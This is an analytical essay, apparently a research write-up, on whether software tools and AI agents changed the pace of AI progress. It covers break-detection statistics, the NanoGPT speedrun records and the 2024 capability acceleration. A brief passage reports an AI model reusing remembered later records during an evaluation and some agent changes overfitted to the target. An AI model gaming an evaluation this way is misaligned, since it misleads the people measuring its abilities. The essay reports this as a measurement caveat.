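Suppose n points are spread evenly over T years, and a tool arrives at the midpoint. Let σ be the noise, meaning the typical distance of a point from the true trend, in doublings. Each half of the series has n/2 points spread over T/2 years, so the squared distances of their dates from the average date add up to about (n/2) × (T/2)²/12, or nT²/96. The standard error of each half's slope is σ divided by the square root of that sum. The difference between two independent slopes has a standard error √2 times as large:

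standard error of the change = √2 × √96 × σ/(T√n) ≈ 13.9σ/(T√n).

If the break date is fixed in advance, an estimated change is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant estimate when the change is real. For 80% power, the true change must be at least 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 plus 0.84. In very small samples, the noise level is itself uncertain, so the true change must be larger. With six data points and three fitted coefficients (a level, a slope and a change of slope), it must be about 4.3 standard errors.

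For six points over seven years, the standard error is 0.81σ. With the actual, uneven dates of the ImageNet records, it is 0.86σ for a bend at TensorFlow's release. The measured pace was 0.75 doublings a year, or one every 16 months. The noise levels in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed noise (doublings) | Smallest detectable change (doublings a year) | Doubling time would have to fall from 16 months to |
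|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.7 months |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 months |
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 months |

The lowest value matches the scatter of the six records around a straight line, which is 0.31 doublings. It is probably too low, since the choice of learning-rate schedule alone moved Hernandez and Brown's efficiency figures by one to two doublings. But even with noise of 0.3, the test would be very weak. If algorithmic progress had stopped completely halfway through, the test would have had only about a 55% chance of detecting the change. If the doubling time had instead shortened from 16 months to 12, the chance would have been about 12%, not much more than the 5% rate of false alarms. Raising that chance to 80% would need about 45 independent records over the same seven years, or about fifteen years of records at the original frequency.

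The language-model data have far more points but also far more noise. When Ho and colleagues used their equation to predict models left out of the fit, the mean squared error was 0.0486. If that error is measured in loss, the typical error is 0.22. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, or loss by 0.105, so the typical error equals about two years of progress, or three doublings of compute (σ = 3). With 231 models over eleven years, the standard error of a slope change is then 0.25 doublings a year. The smallest detectable change is 0.70 doublings a year, which is 49% of the measured pace of 1.43.

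That calculation treats all 231 models as independent, but models from the same paper are likely to share errors. If models come in groups of m and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Groups in the main analysis have at most three models. With groups of three and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the 231 models carry as much information as about 115 independent ones.

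The correlation between compute and publication date can increase the error further. In the data on notable AI systems, it made the standard error of the average yearly rate up to 1.8 times as large. The standard error of a change in slope would grow that much only if the compute trend bent sharply at the same date, and it wouldn't grow at all if compute followed a straight line. Assuming a factor of 1.8 is therefore pessimistic, but it is relevant for 2017 because the growth of language models sped up at about that time. The ImageNet records avoid this problem by holding accuracy fixed.

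| Assumptions, all with noise of three doublings | Smallest detectable change (doublings a year) | Doubling time would have to fall from 8.4 months to |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0.70 | 5.6 months |
| Groups of three with correlated errors | 0.98 | 5.0 months |
| Independent models, error widened 1.8-fold by compute | 1.25 | 4.5 months |
| Groups of three, error widened 1.8-fold | 1.77 | 3.7 months |

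Even the last row may be optimistic. Ho and colleagues' interval for the average doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, implies a standard error of about 0.47 doublings a year. By the reasoning above, the standard error of a slope change at the midpoint would be four times as large, or about 1.9, so only a change of more than five doublings a year would be reliably detectable. That is probably too pessimistic, because much of the uncertainty about the average comes from not knowing how much a doubling of compute is worth, and an error there affects the rates before and after the release in similar ways. The real limit most likely lies between 0.7 and 5 doublings a year, so Ho and colleagues' description of their test as under-powered is fair.

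One-off jumps are no easier to find. If the slope stays the same, the standard error of a level break at the midpoint is 4σ/√n. To be detectable, a jump in the ImageNet series would have to be about 2.1 doublings, or fourfold, even with noise of 0.3. A jump in the language-model series would have to be 2.2 doublings, or nearly fivefold, if the models are independent. The transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain would pass that threshold if everyone had switched on the same day. The 36% speed-up that cuDNN gave Caffe would be far too small, even if FLOP counts could capture it. By comparison, *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) calculates that a planned study of late-night car deaths, with 84 monthly observations, would have an 86.7% chance of detecting a jump of one standard deviation of the noise, whereas the ImageNet series would need a jump of about seven standard deviations.

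A break near the end of a series is much harder to detect than one in the middle. The standard error of a slope change is about twice as large four fifths of the way through as at the midpoint, and 4.6 times as large at nine tenths. FlashAttention and torch.compile fall in roughly the last tenth of the language-model series, so we can learn almost nothing about their effects from it. Climate researchers face the same difficulty. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) examined warming since 1970 and found that, even with more than fifty annual temperatures, the rate of warming would have to rise by at least 67% from 1990, or 133% from 2015, for the change to be detectable in 2024.

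### Series that keep only the records

Hernandez and Brown's trend leaves out the ten models that never set a record, which loses information. Leaving them out also makes the scatter around the record line understate the real uncertainty. A model whose compute requirement comes out too low by luck is more likely to set a record, and it then stops slightly better models from setting one.

Record-only series also depend on how many models researchers try. Suppose measured efficiency varies randomly around a steady trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. On average, the best of ten models will be 0.77 doublings above the trend, and the best of a hundred will be 1.25 above it, so trying ten times as many models raises the record by about half a doubling. This is real progress, of the kind an easier framework might produce, if the variation reflects real differences between algorithms,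 but not if it is measurement error. An analyst can only tell the two apart by measuring the same models more than once.

Successive records are not independent either. ShuffleNet v2 built on ShuffleNet, so any peculiarity in how the first one trained may carry over to the second. Beaulieu and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of correlation in yearly temperatures produced extra breaks around 2000 and 2012, which disappeared once the model accounted for the tendency of warm years to follow warm years.

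### How quickly researchers adopted the tools

All these calculations assume that a tool changes the pace of progress the day it is released. For his article in The Gradient, *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (2019), Horace He counted the papers at major conferences that mentioned PyTorch or TensorFlow. The shares below follow from his counts.

| Conference | PyTorch papers, 2018 | PyTorch share, 2018 | PyTorch papers, 2019 | PyTorch share, 2019 |
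|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 82 | 41% | 280 | 69% |
| NAACL (language) | 12 | 26% | 66 | 76% |
| ACL (language) | 26 | 43% | 103 | 76% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 24 | 31% | 70 | 57% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 23 | 37% | 69 | 57% |
| All five | 167 | 38% | 588 | 67% |

The counts exclude papers that mention both frameworks and papers with authors from Google or Facebook, so they measure uptake among everyone else. For 2023, *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) cites about 80% from Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their software. That is the share of papers naming a framework at NeurIPS, so it isn't strictly comparable with these counts.

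Other communities adopted new tools at different speeds. On Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, PyTorch overtook TensorFlow only in late 2023, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025). Hardware adoption could take even longer. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) found that NVIDIA passed Intel as the most used hardware in computer science papers in 2018, eleven years after the first public version of CUDA.

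However, papers can mention a tool before it has contributed to published results. *Deep Learning in Mining Biological Data* (2020) found that PyTorch already ranked second in mentions across about 2,000 papers from March 2017, two months after its release. Very little research begun after the release could have been published by then.

Suppose PyTorch's uptake rises linearly from zero at its release to 100% four years later. This gives about 38% after a year and a half and 63% after two and a half, close to Horace He's totals for the middle of 2018 and 2019. His totals are dated by conference, so they already include the delay between an experiment and its publication. Assume that researchers who switch take another six months to start improving algorithms faster. If the framework eventually shortens the doubling time from 16 months to 12, it adds 0.25 doublings a year. The extra progress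 then builds up as follows.

| Years after release | Extra doublings if everyone switches at once | Extra doublings with gradual uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.88 |

The sharp bend becomes a gentle curve, and after four and a half years progress follows the same line as if it had bent suddenly two and a half years after the release. The best place to look for a PyTorch effect is therefore the middle of 2019, not the start of 2017, where Ho and colleagues found their large gap. Their 2019 and 2020 cutoffs, which fall on either side of mid-2019, show only marginal differences. The ImageNet series ends in May 2019, too early to show any effect of PyTorch on the discovery of algorithms, because by then PyTorch would have contributed only about 0.11 extra doublings, a 7% reduction in compute.

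This model may exaggerate the delay, because progress at the frontier depends on a few laboratories that may adopt useful tools early. It also treats PyTorch as an addition, although many of its users already had TensorFlow. Still, partial uptake slows detection. In simulations of AI benchmark scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that an acceleration affecting every model was detectable 27% faster than one affecting a quarter of them.

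*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proved that if a trend curves steadily upwards, a break test with enough data will reject a constant rate and pick a precise date for the break, even though nothing happened on that date. Gradual uptake produces this kind of curve, and an innovation whose advantage grows with compute can too.

A date picked at random between January 2014 and July 2017 has a 90% chance of falling within six months of the release of Caffe, cuDNN, TensorFlow or PyTorch. A release near an apparent break is therefore hardly evidence that the release caused it, and allowing for a delay of one to three years makes a match even easier to find.

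### Better ways to look for an effect

An analyst could fix the date, expected delay and effect size before looking at the results. Testing one date instead of searching for one lowers the threshold for a slope change from 2.95 standard errors to 1.95. If the delay is uncertain, searching only the middle 20% of the series is a reasonable compromise, with a threshold of 2.53. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (Cruz, Gillen and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar window around the start of a hospital reform. The window can include dates before the official start because some of the nurses involved began work six months earlier. Google's teams likewise used TensorFlow before its public release.

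The baseline also needs a fixed period. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that if analysts keep updating the trend with new data, a continuous acceleration will raise the baseline too, and they may never observe a break. Analysts can also calculate in advance how much data they need to detect a break, and *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (2024) describes an R function for this. Calculating power afterwards from the estimated break is much less useful. In that paper's example, the plausible range for power ran from 0.158 to 0.998.

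Cruz and colleagues also estimate one common change date for several hospital units, which gives more power than analysing each unit separately. Combining four equally noisy and independent series, such as images, translation, speech and games, would halve the standard error compared with using one, if a tool affected them all equally. This wouldn't rule out other causes, because anything else that affected the whole field in the same year would affect all four series.

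Comparing early and late adopters would help with that. The analyst measures how much the pace changed in each group and subtracts one change from the other, which removes any influence that both groups share. Google's researchers, many of whom had to stay with TensorFlow, seem a natural but imperfect comparison group for PyTorch users because they had unusual amounts of compute. They could also read and copy whatever PyTorch users published, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

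The comparison also needs a lot of data, because splitting a dataset into two equal groups doubles the standard error of the estimate. The groups may also differ little in uptake. PyTorch's share rose by 50 percentage points at NAACL between 2018 and 2019 and by 26 points at ICLR, so comparing them would capture only about a quarter of the full effect.

Rerunning old methods with old and new tools avoids most of these problems, because the analyst can change one thing at a time. Suppose an old method takes 100 hours to train with the old library and 60 with the new one, while a newer method takes 50 and 20. The library speeds up the old method 1.7-fold and the newer one 2.5-fold. Part of the newer method's advantage therefore depends on the library, and no historical trend could have shown this. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline, so the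 reruns should cover more than one old method and more than one scale.

Such experiments need few runs. Training times for ResNet-50 on a single TPU varied by 4.5% in the DAWNBench reruns. With that much noise, five runs with each library would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 9%, whereas a jump in the ImageNet records would have to be fourfold to be detectable.

Reruns cannot show whether a framework leads researchers to try more ideas. To test this, an experimenter could give comparable researchers the same problems, assign the framework at random and count the experiments each person completes. Assuming the standard deviation of these counts is 50% of their average, about 36 people in each group would be enough to detect an increase of one third.

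## The NanoGPT speedrun, where each tool change is recorded

Testing a new tool by rerunning an old method with it takes few runs, and the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has produced a long series of such comparisons. Entrants race to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web pages, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) let them change almost anything except the stream of training text. The code of every record is public and each record usually builds on the last, so when a record only upgrades a library, the drop in training time shows the effect of the upgrade.

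Tool upgrades in the NanoGPT speedrun immediately cut training time by 2% to 30%, but none clearly raised the pace of later records. The contest started only in May 2024, with code that already used fast attention routines and other modern software, so it can measure only what newer tools added.

### From 45 minutes to under 80 seconds

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI coding assistant. It counted an idea as imported if an entrant applied it directly from a paper or library, as adapted if it needed significant changes, and as invented if it originated in the contest.

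Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Measured in doublings of speed, imported ideas accounted for 55% of the progress and invented ideas for 14%. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was the only invention among the first 20 records. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. A third of the later records were inventions. METR's "imported" category includes both new software and techniques from papers, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of tools.

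The record has kept falling since then, but more slowly. djdumpling (2026) describes a May 2026 submission that cut it from 81.8 seconds to 81.2. In June an automated research system from the company Recursive cut it from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. The total speedup is now about 35-fold.

### What each upgrade saved

Four records up to October 2025 involved a major change of tool. The times come from the log in a later copy of *Modded-NanoGPT*.

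| Tool change | Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Time saved | Other changes in the same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.5 | 18 October 2024 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 8% | None listed |
| FlexAttention | 19 November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.03 | 30% | Much longer training sequences |
| PyTorch 2.9 (development version) | 13 July 2025 | 2.966 | 2.896 | 2.4% | None listed |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 September 2025 | 2.812 | 2.731 | 2.9% | Limit on document length, new attention windows |

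FlexAttention is a PyTorch feature that produces fast code for whatever attention pattern a researcher describes. FlashAttention 3 is a newer version of the FlashAttention routine. Together, the four records made training 1.65 times faster, which accounts for about 14% of the doublings in the 31-fold speedup. The three records other than FlexAttention made training 1.15 times faster, or 4% of the doublings.

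Entrants can measure such gains precisely if they use one machine. When djdumpling's team ran the same code ten times, the training time varied by 0.13%. With ten runs before an upgrade and ten after, an entrant could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2%.

Times from different machines are much harder to compare. Code with an official time of roughly 82 seconds took 85.9 seconds on another set of eight H100s that the team rented. Entrants therefore rerun the previous record on their own machine, and the contest's maintainers subtract the measured saving from the official time.

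Some apparent gains and losses come from the rules. After the 21st record, Jordan changed the timing method, which added almost four seconds to the recorded time for the same code, nearly as much as PyTorch 2.9 saved. Part of the change was a ban on an extra compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. A newer tool can also be slower. When Jordan timed the 21st record again in May 2025 with the latest PyTorch, the run took one second longer, although he had also changed how the model handled low-precision numbers.

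### Did later records come faster?

If a tool helped entrants find better ideas, the records after it should have come faster or brought larger gains. This table leaves out the gains from the tool changes themselves and shows how quickly the record fell between those changes.

| Period | Days | Record at start and end (minutes) | Time needed to halve the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon to PyTorch 2.5 | 14 | 24.9 to 13.1 | 15 days |
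| PyTorch 2.5 to FlexAttention | 32 | 12.0 to 7.2 | 43 days |
| FlexAttention to PyTorch 2.9 | 236 | 5.03 to 2.966 | 10 months |
| PyTorch 2.9 to FlashAttention 3 | 52 | 2.896 to 2.812 | 40 months |
| FlashAttention 3 to March 2026 | About 190 | 2.731 to 1.43 | 7 months |

The first row depends heavily on its starting date. Nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024, so if the period starts in May, the halving time before PyTorch 2.5 becomes 80 days instead of 15. With the earlier start, progress seems to speed up after the upgrade instead of slowing down.

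FlexAttention led to some further ideas. Five days after its arrival, an entrant saved another 7% by starting training with a short attention window and then widening it, and later records refined the windows again. But progress became much slower over the following months, most likely because entrants were running out of known techniques to borrow. FlexAttention therefore produced a clear level break, but any boost to the pace of progress was too small to prevent the slowdown.

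The period after FlashAttention 3 looks more like a slope break, since the halving time fell from 40 months to 7. But participation changed at about the same time. No one set a record between 26 January and 24 May 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July and then fell quickly. The entrant classiclarryd set a first record on 13 July 2025, the day of the PyTorch 2.9 upgrade, and then set seven of the twelve records between FlashAttention 3 and late October. A few active newcomers could have produced this acceleration with the old library.

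To allow for changes in participation, METR (2026) estimated the hours of work behind each record. It interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort from the code and discussion. From January 2025, each 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours, with no clear change over time. By this measure, neither of the 2025 tool changes altered the pace.

These estimates are too rough to rule out an effect. For one record, the AI model estimated about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered spending 40. METR also asked how long one experienced engineer would need, rather than how long the work took with the tools available at the time, so the estimates may miss time that better tools saved. Both contributors thought that improvements in their own infrastructure and intuition had roughly cancelled out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If they are right, better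 tools did help, even though the effort needed for progress stayed steady.

The log also leaves out failures, so it doesn't show when a tool caused one. djdumpling's team tried a couple of dozen variations to save 0.6 seconds. In five of them, the time spent compiling new code or running slower routines cancelled the expected gain. For example, training on shorter sequences first should have saved about three seconds, but torch.compile had to prepare new code at each of the three stages, which took longer than the idea saved. A tool can therefore determine which ideas succeed, much as cuDNN did for image networks.

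Inventions could save as much time as the tool upgrades did. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) describes a January 2026 change that saved 5.6 seconds, mostly by giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. FlashAttention 3 and its accompanying changes had saved 4.9 seconds, when runs took much longer.

### Why FlexAttention saved so much

The FlexAttention record changed both the tool and the method. The previous record used sequences of 1,024 tokens and dense attention, in which the model processes each token using every earlier token in its sequence. The new record used sequences of 65,536 tokens.

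A rough count shows that this was practical only with a sparser pattern. Before the model starts learning from its errors, its 124 million parameters require about 248 million operations per token. Attention needs another 4 × 768 operations in each of 12 layers for every earlier token, where 768 is the model's width. With an average of 512 earlier tokens, attention takes

12 × 4 × 768 × 512 ≈ 19 million operations per token.

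For sequences 64 times as long, dense attention would take about 1.2 billion, and the total would rise more than fivefold. Training became faster, so the new code must have skipped most of that work. Jordan lists FlexAttention with sliding windows among the techniques, which let each token attend only to nearby text.

But the skipped work explains little of the 30% saving over the previous record. Attention had taken only about 7% of the operations per token, so removing it completely would have saved no more than that. Most of the saving must have come from learning as much from fewer tokens or from carrying out operations faster. Training on fewer tokens takes fewer FLOP, so it counts as algorithmic progress even when a new tool makes it possible.

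### Fewer operations or faster execution

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP used for each record. Between 2024 and 2026, training time fell almost exactly in proportion to FLOP. Everything else, including faster code and lower-precision numbers, contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup. Jordan's token counts support this. By early 2025, entrants had cut the training text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, and training time had fallen 15.3-fold, or 1.12 times as much.

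If that is right, most of FlexAttention's 1.43-fold gain probably came from needing fewer FLOP. A series based on FLOP would then count most of it as algorithmic progress, but would miss the two PyTorch upgrades.

The 1.1-fold figure is a net result, however. The two PyTorch upgrades alone gave a 1.12-fold gain, and switching the model's internal signals to 16-bit numbers brought the total to 1.18-fold. Either the FLOP estimates are slightly off, or other changes used the chips less efficiently. Muon probably did, since it added work even as it reduced the training needed. Two weeks later, an entrant cut the training time by 14% by dividing that work among the chips. Some software gains only make up for losses elsewhere, as with utilisation in large laboratories.

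Gundlach suspects that faster execution mattered more before 2024, because the contest's starting code was already highly optimised. To estimate its earlier contribution, he compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, up to about $50,000, with the $672 that Karpathy spent on reproducing it in 2024. Computation had become about 11 times cheaper, and Karpathy needed roughly a third of the FLOP. Together, these savings would reduce the cost to about $1,515, which is still 2.25 times what Karpathy spent. Gundlach uses that factor of 2.25 as his estimate of the gain from everything else, mainly better use of the chips.

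This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI made ten passes over GPT-2's training text. If the true number was 20, almost no gain remains. The price comparison, however, may understate the gain. Gundlach uses a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, a 16-bit peak that it reaches only when half of the model's weights are zero. The peak for ordinary training is about half that, and using it would double the remaining gain to about 4.5-fold.

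METR cites a much larger estimate by Parker Whitfill, who found that training a GPT-2-level model on fixed hardware had become 707 times faster since 2019. This figure should be well above 31-fold because it starts five years before the contest and includes faster execution. Gundlach estimates that the cost fell about 75-fold over the same period. According to METR, both analyses imply that FLOP efficiency grew roughly 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which comes to 27- to 41-fold over seven years. In Whitfill's case, this would leave a factor of 17 to 26 for faster execution and anything else outside the FLOP count.

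Part of the gap may come from how Gundlach and Whitfill treat training data. Gundlach separately estimates that better data, and better use of it, gave small models another saving of about tenfold. Multiplying his 75-fold estimate by ten gives 750-fold, close to Whitfill's result. If the gap instead comes from faster execution, tools contributed far more before 2024 than Gundlach's 2.25-fold figure suggests.

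These measures are easy to confuse. METR's July article describes a 700-fold fall in the compute needed for a GPT-2-level model, although its April article says Whitfill's figure includes faster execution. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation of a 600-fold fall in cost, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, but much of that fall came from cheaper chips.

The savings may also differ for larger models. When Jordan applied the contest's methods to a 350-million-parameter model in January 2025, training became 12 times faster, compared with 15 times for the small model. An earlier version cut the cost of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 2.5, while making the small model at least 3.4 times faster to train. Both tests suggest that much of the gain carries over, but the models were far smaller than current frontier models. Because the contest keeps the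 model small, its results also cannot show how the benefit of some innovations grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues measured.

### AI agents as a new research tool

AI agents can write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, so they could affect the pace of research more directly than a library does. By April 2026, four records in the log were credited jointly to an agent and a human. The first, in September 2025, cut the training time by 1.2%. One agent discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. METR found no deep ideas among the four, but the ideas in recent human records were often no deeper. It is unclear how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

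In METR's July experiments, six AI models each started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR roughly estimates that each 1% cut takes $2,500 of human labour, so people would have saved about 4% for the same money. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth adopting, because some changes were tuned too closely to the exact target.

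Starting agents from an old record can make them look better than they are. METR found that in earlier runs starting from the 12th record, Claude Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records. None of the models showed knowledge of records after the 78th.

Agents have been more successful on a separate track that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human record of 2,990 steps. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer. Together, the agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours.

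The results improved sharply over the summer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, which closed 82% of the gap to the latest claimed record of 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. Prime Intellect usually gave each model at least three day-long runs and continued only the most promising one, so these results are better than a typical run's. It found no fundamentally new method in any of the results.

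This progress had not sped up improvement on the main track by June 2026. Between March and June, the record fell from 85.6 seconds to 77.5. At that pace, it would take about 21 months to halve, compared with 7 months in the preceding period. Three months is too short to establish a slowdown, and agents may have compensated for new ideas becoming harder to find.

It will also be hard to isolate any effect of AI by comparing human and agent records, because recent human records can involve AI too. djdumpling's team used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to look for ideas, although people submitted the result under their own names. The log's four AI credits therefore understate how widely entrants used AI.

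## The 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities

AI agents had not visibly sped up the NanoGPT record by June 2026, but benchmark scores show that the best AI models began improving almost twice as fast as before in about April 2024. Analysts could detect this break because it was large, new models came out often, and most models had been tested on several benchmarks. The break is in model capabilities, not in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A new training method and heavier use of compute when models answer questions explain it better than new research tools do.

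### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks cover too short a period to show a change of pace, because the best models soon score close to 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and four colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind joined many benchmarks into one long series. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%.

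Ho's team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but two models that were not tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that share a benchmark with each. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team gave WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

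On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and that they would score 17% and 93% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. The same improvement adds 10 points on WinoGrande and 76 on the imaginary benchmark, so a sudden rise on a single benchmark is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

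The fit doesn't use dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Its main simplification is that it describes each model with one number, which can't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Some Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark than their overall capability would predict.

### Fast detection, with many false alarms

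Ho's team simulated an acceleration to test whether they could detect it. In the simulation, capabilities improved faster after a known date, while new benchmarks grew harder at a steady rate. The team generated benchmark scores and estimated capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models and compared the slopes on either side. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a set threshold.

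With a realistic amount of noise, the method typically detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold speedup only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

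The method detects accelerations quickly partly because it is prone to false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period covered. If an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, an alarm raises that chance only to 40%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the chance would rise to 83%. Ho's team therefore recommends using the method to prompt further investigation.

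### The break in spring 2024

When the team applied the method to real models, the capability trend steepened in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the team's twofold threshold, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration. The shortfall is tiny, and the method's high rate of false alarms is a better reason not to rely on this result alone.

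Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has a different scale and is updated regularly. In data from December 2021 onwards, it found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It warns that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the earlier rate depends on them.

A rough calculation shows why this break is easier to detect than one in the ImageNet records. If 20 record-setting models over four years were scattered around the trend by 2 points, the standard error of a change in slope would be about 1.6 points a year. The observed change of 7 points a year would then be 4.5 standard errors, above the 2.95 needed when an analyst searches most of the series for a break. If the pace of the ImageNet records had doubled at TensorFlow's release, the change would have been only 2.9 standard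 errors, even with the lowest plausible noise. Reliable detection with six data points requires about 4.3.

The trend break came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Such models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that earn a reward. Some of the capability estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* may explain why the dates differ.

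| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 1.81 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 2.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | No | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.65 |

GPT-4.5 was 0.49 units more capable than GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier. GPT-5 improved on o1-mini by the same amount in only eleven months. Reasoning models therefore improved about twice as fast, and they started from a higher level. A straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 gives a capability score of 1.97 in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 2.16.

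If a fitted line can bend but not jump, that gap makes the bend appear too early. The line through o1-mini and GPT-5, extended backwards, meets the other line in about January 2024. A bend in spring 2024 is therefore compatible with a change that began that September. Something may also have changed earlier, since the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, gained 0.16 units in four months, almost twice the average pace from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

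### Eight curves and four measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested for an acceleration by comparing how well different curves predicted later data. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. One curve was a straight line, one allowed a single bend, and one gave reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines. The other five bent upwards smoothly, the steepest approaching infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over six months. Flexible curves have no automatic advantage in this test, because a curve fitted to noise in the earlier data will predict new models badly.

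Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The lines showed a one-off jump (a level break) followed by growth two to three times as fast (a slope break). In a later update, Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

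However, several of the smooth curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. Epoch AI also knew that reasoning models had done well when it decided to separate them, which gave the separate lines an advantage. The three measures overlap too, because the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data include all three main sources for the mathematics index.

Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster. It filled in the days between records in two ways, and the main conclusions held.

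The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether models can write machine learning programs for unusual problems. A single straight line predicted its scores best. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, progress under those conditions really was steadier.

But WeirdML also had little power to show a break, because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. When models appear at a constant rate, the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period to the power 1.5, so one year of early data gives a standard error 2.8 times as large as two years would. The earlier pace is so uncertain that even a doubling of it could go unnoticed. WeirdML is a reason to doubt that every ability sped up, but it hardly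 counts against the other three results.

### Time horizons

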